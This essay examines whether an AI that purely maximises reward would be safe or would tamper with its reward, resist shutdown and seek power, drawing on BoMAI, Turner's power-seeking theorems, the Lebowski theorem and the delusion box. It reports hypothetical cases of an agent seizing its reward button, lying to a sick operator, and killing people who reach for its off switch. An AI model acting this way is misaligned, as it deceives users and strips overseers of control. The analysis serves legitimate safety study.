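# Whether reward alone could make an advanced AI safe and self-limiting

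## What is being asked, and what counts as a built-in constraint?

Alignment theory is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. One debate in the field concerns an AI that does nothing except maximise a reward signal, a number it receives at each step as a score for its behaviour. On one view, a very capable AI of this kind would be safe by default, because it could easily get a high score and, once it had secured the score and the means to keep it, would have no further reason to interfere with people. On the opposite view, the same AI would be very dangerous, because people can take the score away. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the meaning of "reward alone", which leaves open how much designers may add before the phrase no longer applies.

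### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The program is the agent, and everything it cannot change at will is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes some information about the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward.

In a standard teaching example, a mobile robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive back to its charger. It gets 1 point for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. For example, the policy could be to search when the battery is full and recharge when it is low, or to search all the time.

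A good policy earns a lot of reward, but over what stretch of time? A robot that counted only the very next reward would never recharge, because recharging earns nothing at the moment when the robot does it. So researchers add up future rewards as well, usually with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a reward once for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

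The sum G is called the return. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, rewards far in the future count for nearly as much as present ones, and the agent has a long horizon. If the task never ends and γ is exactly 1, the return can grow without limit, and then it can't be used to compare policies. Designers therefore usually set γ below 1 or split the task into finite episodes. A reward maximiser is an idealised agent that follows whichever policy has the highest expected return.

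Suppose an agent receives 1 point per time step while a reward button is down and 0 while it is up. If the button stays down forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If the people in charge keep it down nine steps in ten on average, the expected return is 90, so a reward maximiser could gain at most 10 points by controlling the button. If the designers instead gave 6 points for a pressed button and 5 for a released one, both returns would rise by 500 and the gap would still be 10, so long as the agent could count on the extra 5 whatever it did.

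In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use a similar button to explain what can go wrong. Their example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an extremely capable reward learner that no computer could run. Programmers press the button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI could earn a fair amount of reward by working out what the programmers want, but it would earn more by taking control of the button. This is called reward tampering, or wireheading, which means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

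The textbook picture of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can't tamper with how its reward is computed, because that computation defines the task. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", since they stand outside the world they act on, as a player stands outside a video game. A real machine is part of its world. Its reward button is an object in a room with a wire behind it, and a capable enough agent can reach both.

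### Reward and utility

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing reward from utility, which are easy to confuse. A robot with a camera might receive a reward at each step equal to the number of blue pixels in the camera image. If the robot maximises reward, its best policy is to hold a blue screen in front of the lens and then make sure that nobody takes the screen away.

A utility maximiser, by contrast, ranks states of the world by a function that it holds itself, whatever signal it receives. If the robot's function counts the blue objects in its model of the world, covering the lens with a blue screen adds one object at most, so the robot would do better to paint things blue. To make a utility maximiser that sat in front of a blue screen, the designers would have to make its function depend on what the camera records.

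The two robots would also treat changes to themselves differently. If each could alter the code that counts blue so that the count was always enormous, the utility maximiser would judge the plan by its current function and rate it poorly, since it would lead to no more blue objects and probably to fewer. The reward maximiser has no such function. It treats the process that turns a scene into a number as part of the environment, something to learn about and to alter if that would increase its reward.

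The hope that a reward maximiser would restrain itself draws on the fact that putting up a screen takes far fewer resources than filling the world with blue objects. But the robot still has to keep the screen in place, and much of the dispute is about how much that takes.

### The ideal maximiser and the trained system

Nobody has built a reward maximiser in the strict sense. Developers train a system with an algorithm that runs it, scores what it does, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. That procedure does not guarantee that the finished system will aim for a high score.

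In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes developers who deliberately give an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that aim by training it to want someone to press its reward button. He expects this to be comparatively easy because a button press is concrete, so the part of the learning process that works out what earned the reward should identify it more readily than something like "a desire to be helpful". The discussion beneath *Reward button alignment* contrasts this with an AI that is rewarded for putting trash away and comes to value doing so. It could press the reward button itself, but it avoids this because the reward would change its values and make it care less about trash. The idea is that a learning agent will come to value something that accompanied reward in the past before it comes to value reward itself.

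A reward-seeker is a trained system whose behaviour is driven by a wish to score well. We need evidence to tell whether a given system is one. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* calls such motives quite plausible and mentions "various signs" of them in existing systems. A proof about reward maximisers applies to a trained system only to the extent that the system resembles a reward maximiser. We could not tell from the return formula whether the trash-sorting AI was safe or dangerous.

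### Three claims that can come apart

Someone who asks whether the agent with the button would be safe could mean any of these:

- The reward-maximising policy is benign: an agent that follows it does people no serious harm and leaves them in control of their own affairs.
- The reward-maximising policy is self-limiting: at some point the agent stops acquiring resources and influence of its own accord.
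- The agent is harmless after it has acquired a great deal, however it came by it.

The word "benign" has been disputed before. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room and, in the limit of long experience, gains nothing from power outside it. Cohen's forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), at first described the agent as benign. The commenter Wei Dai objected that it would still hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. He also gave a more everyday example, in which the operator asks whether certain symptoms call for emergency treatment and the right answer is yes. BoMAI would answer no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. Cohen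 conceded part of the objection, agreeing that the agent can only do tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving. He also changed "benign" in the title to "unambitious", which was what he had formally shown, though he still suspected that the agent was benign too.

The sick operator shows how an agent can have no designs on the world and still do harm. The reverse combination is possible too. An agent could earn its button presses honestly and spend decades buying up solar panels that nobody else wanted, in which case it would be benign, at least so far, without being self-limiting. (Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, notes that power is useful to a great many goals, which is the usual reason for expecting an agent to keep acquiring.)

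The claim that an agent will be harmless afterwards is weaker than it sounds. It would be true of an agent that took over every power station on a continent, ruined the people who depended on them, and harmed nobody from then on. Self-limitation doesn't guarantee later harmlessness either. An agent that locks its operators out, props its reward button down with a brick and wants nothing more has stopped acquiring, but it may still attack anyone who comes near the brick.

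The word "benign" is also ambiguous. One agent might leave people unharmed because it cares about them, and another because harming them would gain it nothing. A pure reward maximiser can only be the second sort, because people matter to its objective only through their effect on the reward. It therefore behaves well only while no harmful policy would yield more reward. Cohen and colleagues compare the danger to the way humans threaten many other species without ill will.

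An agent may still choose a harmful policy when a harmless one earns the same reward. In BoMAI's formal definition, the agent breaks such ties arbitrarily. If walking round a field of crops and walking through it bring the same return, nothing in the objective favours walking round. To be sure that an indifferent agent behaves harmlessly, one would want the harmless policy to earn strictly more reward than every harmful one, which is hard to achieve with a signal that measures only whether a button is down.

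### What would count as a constraint

Then there is the word "alone". A built-in constraint is a limit that designers place on the agent's objective, planning or surroundings, beyond the plain instruction to maximise reward. The main candidates are these:

- A cap on reward, so that beyond some level nothing the agent does can earn it more.
- A short horizon, through a low discount factor or through episodes that end soon.
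- A penalty term, an amount that the designers subtract from the reward for things they want less of. They might take off half a point for each computer that the agent brings under its control.
- A physical enclosure, such as a sealed room or a guarded button.
- A rule on how the agent evaluates plans, which replaces the simple search for the plan with the highest expected reward.

Some of these constraints are hard to tell apart from the plain instruction. The agent with the button already has a cap, since it can never get more than 1 point per step. It also needs some horizon, because without a discount factor below 1 or a last step its return could be infinite. So a designer cannot remove the horizon to test reward by itself, and can only choose how long to make it. A short horizon looks like a constraint mainly when someone has chosen it for safety. Penalties raise a similar problem,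 because every reward signal favours some outcomes over others, and the agent maximises a reward that includes a penalty just as it would any other reward.

An enclosure is more clearly an addition to reward, but it is easy to assume one without noticing. *Reward button alignment* assumes security good enough that the AGI cannot feasibly get round it, either by getting at the button or by manipulating people. If an agent behaves well under that assumption, its good behaviour is partly due to the security.

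Rules about how an agent judges plans can go further and change what kind of agent it is. Demski and Garrabrant discuss Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which runs the expected outcome of each plan through its current reward-issuing box rather than predicting what the box will output. Plans to hack the box therefore do not score well, because the unhacked box evaluates them. This removes the motive to tamper, although the designers still have to specify which outcomes should score well. The agent is a utility maximiser by the distinction drawn with the blue-pixel robot, but Demski and Garrabrant note that other researchers have counted such agents as a form of reinforcement learning, so whether Dewey's design counts as a success for reward depends on whose usage one follows.

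Under quantilization, another such rule, the designers supply a range of actions that they trust on average, and the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of them instead of maximising. If the average error in the scores is below c, the agent overestimates its choice by at most c/f in expectation. With an average error of 0.001 points and a pick from the top 1%, the bound is 0.1 points. Narrowing the pick to the top 0.01% raises the bound to 10 points, so the protection weakens as the agent optimises harder.

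BoMAI is the best test of what counts as a built-in constraint, because it combines two of the candidate constraints without changing the instruction to maximise reward. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is shut, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until that episode is over and its rewards have already been given, so power outside the room cannot increase them.

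Cohen and colleagues present this as a defence of reinforcement learning as a path to AGI, and in one sense it is, because their agent maximises only reward, with no penalty for ambition and no concern for people. They also say that without some such arrangement the default is dangerous, and that tampering "is just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". The later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), adds that no designer can close every loophole in the procedure by which an advanced agent gets its reward. The design therefore needs both the room and the short episode. If it had only the room, the walls would have to hold an agent with something to gain outside, and if it had only the short episode, the agent could still use the outside world before the episode ended.

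Whether BoMAI is a case of reward producing restraint depends on how we classify its episode length and sealed room. If they are ordinary parts of setting up a learning task, then it is, at least in theory and in the limit. If they are constraints, the restraint comes from them, and "reward alone" describes an agent with neither. That agent has a long horizon, can act freely in the world, and can consider every available means of keeping the reward button pressed.

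## Does maximising reward make an AI acquire ever more resources?

An agent that gets 1 point for every step on which its button is down has an obvious reason to keep the button down. It is less obvious why it would want money, computers or power stations, since none of these can raise its reward above 1 point per step. The usual argument that it would want them anyway goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who proposed in 2008 that AI systems of very different designs would share certain "basic drives".

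### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro argued that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more energy, materials and computing power, and it will achieve nothing more once someone switches it off. A system that plans well will therefore tend to acquire resources and protect itself, even if its designers asked for neither. Crawford (2023) lists the goals that people usually derive this way as self-preservation, self-improvement, resources and power. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known formulation of this idea, which is now called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another, and the claim is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones.

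The word "drive" suggests an urge like hunger. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we should speak of unintended instrumental actions instead. That term suits an agent that chooses actions to maximise its total future utility, because it takes resources whenever doing so increases the total. This acquisitiveness comes from the maximising itself, so designers can't remove it as a separate part.

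Hibbard describes a machine whose only instruction is to play chess as well as possible. It might dismantle our infrastructure, and even our bodies, to build itself more circuits. It might also smash an opposing chess machine that was likely to beat it.

More circuits would make the chess machine play better, so extra resources directly raise its score. The button agent benefits from them only if they make it more likely to keep collecting its point.

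### What security is worth

Suppose that the button is down and the agent collects 1 point per step. At the end of each step there is a chance h, the hazard, that the agent loses its reward for good, perhaps because someone disconnects the button or a flood destroys the machine. The agent does not discount. It is certain of the first point, gets the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Its expected future reward is

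1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h

This is the formula for the discounted return with 1 − h in place of γ. The agent expects 100 points with a hazard of 0.01, 1,000 if it cuts the hazard to 0.001, and 10,000 at 0.0001. The reward per step stays the same, so all of the gain comes from collecting it for longer.

Under this formula, further protection matters more to an agent that is already well protected. Lowering the hazard from 0.010 to 0.009 adds about 11 points, while lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 adds 500.

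The agent would also give up a lot of reward to become safer. Suppose it can cut its hazard to a tenth by building defences for some number of steps, during which it earns nothing and still faces the old hazard. The table gives the largest number of steps for which this would be worthwhile.

| Hazard now | Expected future reward now | Longest unpaid spell worth accepting for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
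| 0.01 | 100 | 229 steps |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,301 steps |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 23,024 steps |

So a fixed maximum reward per step does not by itself make the agent stop acquiring resources. If two power stations would protect the button better than one, and three better than two, the agent has a reason to get all three.

### When more protection stops paying

The agent does have reasons to stop, but they depend on its circumstances. The simplest is that if the next reduction in the hazard is small and takes a long time to arrange, the agent gets more reward by collecting what is already available than by pursuing that reduction.

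Another is risk. An agent that tries to seize a power station might fail, and the people who stop it might take its button away for good. If p is the chance of that, and success would lower the hazard from h to h′, the attempt is worthwhile only when p is less than 1 − h′/h. An agent that could lower its hazard from 0.01 to 0.001 would accept up to a 90% chance of losing everything, while one that could only go from 0.001 to 0.0009 would accept at most 10%, because it has proportionally less safety to gain. Acquiring resources can also raise the hazard directly, if it gives people who had ignored the agent a reason to unplug it.

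Finally, there may be hazards that no amount of resources can prevent. Suppose one such hazard has a 0.001 chance of occurring at each step. The agent's expected future reward can then never exceed 1,000 points. Once it has reduced all the other hazards to a combined chance of 0.00001 per step, it can expect about 990 points, and eliminating them would add only about 10 more. The agent would stop as soon as the next improvement meant giving up more than 10 points.

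Whether a reward maximiser keeps acquiring therefore depends partly on what threatens it. If the remaining threats are ones that more land, guards or spare machines would reduce, it has a reason to get them. (With a discount factor below 1, survival in the far future would also count for less, however little protection cost.)

### Agents that can run out

The button agent faces a fixed hazard until it acts to reduce it. In many real tasks, the hazard depends on how much the agent has in reserve, as with a trading firm that must close when its money runs out. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. An agent stops for good if its budget reaches zero. The designers ask it only to maximise total reward over a set number of rounds and give it no built-in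 preference for risk or caution.

The agent still shows both a tendency to gamble and a tendency to be cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues split the value of the agent's position into two terms. The first is the reward it expects on the next round. This term favours gambling because the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, so an agent with 10 points left loses 10 points whether the outcome is bad or terrible. The second is the reward it expects on later rounds. This term favours caution because the agent gets that reward only if it hasn't run out of budget.

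Their worked example is an AI assistant talking to someone with limited patience. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and if it runs out, the person ends the conversation. The assistant can choose between three replies:

- It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1 point.
- It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 points nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise.
- It can give an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise.

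The three answers average 1, 7 and 4.5 points, so the moderate answer is best for the person. But with 10 points of satisfaction left and one round to go, the assistant can lose at most 10 points. For the assistant, the averages become 1, 8 and 9, so it picks the extremely detailed answer.

The result is different for a long conversation with the same numbers. If 1,000 rounds remain, the assistant can still earn several thousand points, so a 5% chance of ending the conversation reduces its expected reward far more than a few dull rounds would. It does better to ask for detail until satisfaction is above 20, when one disappointing answer can no longer end the conversation. It builds up this reserve without being told to, and the reserve is useful only because it keeps the rewards coming. The reserve also has a sensible size, because a few hundred points would cover almost any run of bad luck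 and a million would hardly help further.

Unlike in the button agent's setting, reward and reserves are the same thing here, but the pattern is similar in that an agent gambles when it has little to lose and becomes protective when it has a long future ahead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also note that the people an agent works for may not face the same consequences as the agent. After a bankruptcy, a trading agent collects nothing and owes nothing, while its owners may still have debts to pay.

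### The power-seeking theorems

So far the reward has been known. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how much one can predict about an optimal agent without knowing its reward. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. Such a process has states, actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. Turner and colleagues left the reward function unspecified and asked which actions would be optimal for most possible reward functions.

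They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take the best return that an agent starting there could get under one reward function, and average this over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the expected return of the best policy from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent had no control over it. Without the factor in front, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

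Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down can be in only one state, where the reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, an agent that values future rewards as much as immediate ones has a power of 3/4.

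Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and settle into any of three others. The four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, and the agent values future rewards as much as immediate ones, so only the outcome it ends up in matters. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in 3 cases out of 4. If the agent could reach 99 outcomes by staying on, avoiding shutdown would be optimal 99 times in 100.

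Turner and colleagues' proof relies on symmetry, so it does not require the rewards to be independent draws. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's number with that of another outcome gives a reward function, made from the same numbers, under which staying on is best. If the four numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 3 in 6 of these, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that something is true for "most" reward functions, they mean that, among the rearrangements of every reward function, it is true at least as often as it is false.

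The symmetry holds only if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, with only the labels changed. A single shutdown state is easy to copy, so the result covers many environments in which an agent can be switched off or destroyed. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The result is harder to apply to comparisons between two ways of staying on, because the required symmetry is less common.

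None of this yet shows that an agent would acquire ever more resources. The theorems concern keeping options open, and shutdown is an extreme way of closing them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorems add little about the button agent, since we know what it is rewarded for. It gets no reward after a shutdown and some if it stays on, so it avoids shutdown whatever most other agents would do.

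### What Turner's results leave open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their agents always follow an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do. Their agents also see the whole state of the environment, which is unusual in real tasks. They do not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power, and they say they do not yet understand when power-seeking would take power away from others.

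They also show that the optimal action does not always lead to greater power. In one small environment, one first move leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three lasting outcomes. Another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach two of those outcomes. When the rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1, the move to greater power is optimal in one third of cases. In the rest, the best outcome can be reached by both routes, and the agent does better to take the more direct one, through the state with less power.

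In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality. He proves similar tendencies for many decision-making procedures whose goals depend on adjustable parameters, and finds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. This partly answers the complaint about optimal policies, but the result still concerns the share of possible settings, and training doesn't choose among settings at random. Designers also try to specify a good reward, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper, though they add that rewards without a bad incentive to seek power may be hard to specify.

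The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He says that an argument for catastrophe has to establish that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

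This is a good reply for an agent with several goals that restrain one another, but not for a pure reward maximiser, which has one objective and would rob the bank if that raised its expected reward. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that states may seek power without wiping out all their competitors, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. A pure reward maximiser has no such concern, so only drawbacks and risks like those already described would make it stop short.

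Thorstad also objects by replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent might count sheep in one state and do something equally harmless in the next. If staying out of Dreamland leads to three lasting outcomes and Dreamland contains ten, the reasoning in the small example implies that the agent should enter Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. Thorstad sees two possible responses. Defenders of the original argument could accept this result, but then developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching the agent about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, counting states doesn't reliably predict what the agent would do, which undermines the original argument about shutdown because it relied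 on counting states.

The objection shows how much the answer depends on how one divides the world into outcomes. The button agent needs only one room if it keeps getting reward there, and ten rooms for counting sheep are worth nothing to it if it gets no reward in any of them.

Thorstad also asks why rearranged rewards should matter. An agent maximises the values it has, regardless of how else those values could have been assigned. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to do harm. The same might be true of an AI trained in a reasonable environment. The theorems describe what to expect when we know nothing about the reward, but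 Thorstad argues that we usually know something. How much we know about the values training instils is an empirical question, which neither he nor Turner settles by proof.

### Random desires and different kinds of power

Two other philosophers approach the subject through decision theory, without assuming that the agent maximises a sum of rewards. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such an agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. Thorstad reports that it may also tend to keep its options open.

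These biases can be very small. An agent with ten choices is biased towards one of them if it picks that one 11% of the time. Gallow also doubts that keeping options open means disempowering people, because a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. He thinks the support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe is weak at best.

Gallow's calculations treat the agent's liking for one possible world as independent of its liking for any other, which isn't true of most actual goals. The button agent likes every world in which its button stays down, however different those worlds are otherwise, and dislikes all others. This agent has much more than a slight bias towards leaving less to chance, because it can gain only by reducing the hazard.

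In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends more of the original idea, replying to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the same critique. Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several final outcomes. By choosing a strategy, the agent chooses a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for those outcomes. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

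On Tarsney's simplest definition, position A gives more power than position B if A offers every lottery available in B, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A than B, since A can't be worse and might be better. (By "random" Tarsney means that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.) On a stricter definition, A must allow the agent to shift every lottery available in B at least slightly in any direction. An agent with random goals will then choose A with probability 1, because A lets it get a little more of whatever it wants.

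Gallow had warned that, under some definitions of power, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that these first results are elementary but thinks they are still informative. They cover survival, for example, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. They also imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power.

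The difficulty is that real choices seldom line up so neatly. Most of them open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict which way an agent with random goals is more likely to go in every case. His proof compares two positions. With ten possible outcomes, they look like this:

- In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
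- In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, and the other nine have a chance of 1 in 12 each.

An easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets 1 in the first position and about 0.92 in the second. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, and gets about 0.11 in the first position and 0.25 in the second. The easy-to-please agent needs to be able to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent needs to be able to reach the one good outcome, so which position gives more power depends on what the agent values.

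Tarsney's distinction helps explain why the button agent's need for resources is unusual. Once its button is down, almost any future satisfies its goal, as long as nobody lifts the button. It resembles the agent that is easy to satisfy, and protection is more useful to it than the ability to remake the world. Hibbard's chess machine is closer to the agent that is hard to satisfy, at least if each extra circuit improves its play.

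Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. The button agent and its operators could be in either situation, depending on whether the operators might ever want the button up.

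Tarsney's theorems are most predictive when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Absolute power would be at least as good as any other position for any agent, and near-absolute power would be nearly as good. Even then, he makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without it, and for cases where seeking it would require great sacrifices. He thinks the convergence result may not be very informative in a world of many powerful parties, like the present one.

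The button agent can judge how good its prospects already are by comparing the hazard under human control with the hazard under its own. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per step if people run the button and 0.00095 if the agent takes control, and that a failed attempt to take control would end its rewards for good. The agent should try only if its chance of success is more than 95%. If taking control would lower the hazard to 0.0001, a chance of just over 10% would be enough.

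## If an AI could set its own reward to the maximum, would it stop there?

So far, the button agent has protected its reward by controlling what surrounds the button. It might instead overwrite the reward stored in memory with the highest possible number. If it can do that, controlling power stations to protect the button seems unnecessary.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed in a tweet that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the lazy hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018) reposted the tweet that April in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as a tongue-in-cheek answer to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that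 turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how much work that was and alter itself to stop caring about paperclips. The post also cites a forerunner, Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine compares doing its task with getting out of it and picks whichever is easier.

*The Lebowski Theorem*, an online essay, tries to state as charitably as possible the argument that for any catastrophic plan, some harmless kind of tampering would get an AI the same score sooner and more reliably. Its example is an AI that maximises the number of smiles its cameras detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had warned that such an AI might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. But it could also make the cameras transmit pictures of smiles, add to the smile count directly, or rewrite its code so that the count was always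 the largest number the machine could store. All of these would be quicker than filling space with smiley faces and less likely to fail.

If that is right, a reward that is easy to hack might act as a safeguard. An AI clever enough to hack its reward would have no reason to become cleverer, so it would stop improving before it could threaten anyone. Some safety research would then be counterproductive, because closing off the easy hacks might keep an AI working on its task until it was capable enough to find the difficult ones. But the safeguard wouldn't last long, because nobody builds an AI to hack its own reward. A company whose AI did nothing else would fix the loophole whatever safety researchers thought.

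Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with drugs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) recounts the original wireheading experiment of 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum discussion, one participant argues that an AI able to change its own rewards would be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". Another replies that this depends on how a high reward affects the AI's thinking. People can't think clearly during an intense high, and if an AI had the same weakness, anyone could switch it off. But an AI might plan just as well when its reward was high, and then it could seize control of the off switch. Human addicts also keep other motives, including a strong reluctance to kill their friends, whereas a pure reward maximiser has no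 motive except reward.

The word "harder" is also misleading, because people avoid hard tasks partly because effort is unpleasant, while a reward maximiser has no reason to avoid effort unless it lowers the reward. *AGI and Wireheading* compares the situation to a chess game in which Alice is winning and Bob refuses to resign. Alice takes another pawn, even if this only raises her chance of winning from 99.999% to 99.9991%, because it is her turn and that is her best move. An AI that had just hacked its reward would also still have to choose its next action. A participant who thought that wiping out humanity would be excessive still described an AI that would keep acting. He suggested that it could kill the first person who reached for the switch and threaten everyone else, and he expected people to leave it alone after dozens or hundreds of deaths.

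### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) is an early formal treatment of the question. Their agents are variants of AIXI, the reward learner that no computer could run. Each agent has a delusion box, which stands for any means of altering its own inputs before it receives them. At every step, the agent acts in the world and supplies a program for the box. The initial program leaves the inputs unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports the maximum reward of 1.

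At first, the agent isn't sure that it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and r the average reward it expects per step if it has a box but doesn't use it. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P × 1, because it gets the maximum whenever the box is real. If it doesn't try, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. This last term is deliberately generous, since it supposes that in a world without a box the agent would earn the maximum by ordinary means. Using the box is better when

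P > P × r + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If r is 0.9, as it is for a button agent whose operators keep the button down nine steps in ten, the threshold is about 91%. These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent might start when it is less sure, because the calculation favours leaving the box alone.

In this part of the paper, the agents are immortal, and the Lebowski theorem holds up well. An agent that can report a reward of 1 to itself forever has nothing to gain from doing anything else. Its actions in the world all tie for best, and the model breaks ties by a fixed ordering, so the agent's effect on its surroundings depends on which action comes first in that ordering.

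Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by placing its code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also define a survival agent, which gets 1 for every step at which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. With the box, the reward agent gets 1 per step for as long as its code is intact, and 0 once something has replaced the code. The survival agent would get the same rewards, so the two agents rank every plan in the same way.

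The result depends on some special assumptions:

- The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box report 0.
- The box changes the reward that the agent receives but leaves it with accurate information about the world, including what its true reward would have been.
- The agent already knows exactly how its environment works, plans perfectly, and runs on an infinitely fast computer.

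The result depends heavily on how the simpleton behaves. If this replacement program also made the box report 1, the agent would lose nothing by the change and would have no reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and say only that it is reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly. But the underlying point applies beyond this special case. Once an agent gets the maximum reward at every step whatever it does, its plans can differ only in how long the reward lasts.

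Tampering removes one restraint on acquiring resources, which is a problem for the optimistic case. Before tampering, the button agent sometimes had a reason to stop building defences, because it could spend the time earning reward instead. After tampering, it receives 1 point per step whatever else it does, so building defences no longer reduces its reward.

An agent that wants to survive won't necessarily try to conquer anything. Ring and Orseau mention that a goal-seeking agent that wants to use its delusion box undisturbed might hide or negotiate as well as eliminate threats. They also describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually gives up that action for good, so it would never find out if the action later became safe. A survival agent could therefore be timid or aggressive, depending on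 whether acting or doing nothing puts it at more risk.

### Setting the reward and keeping it

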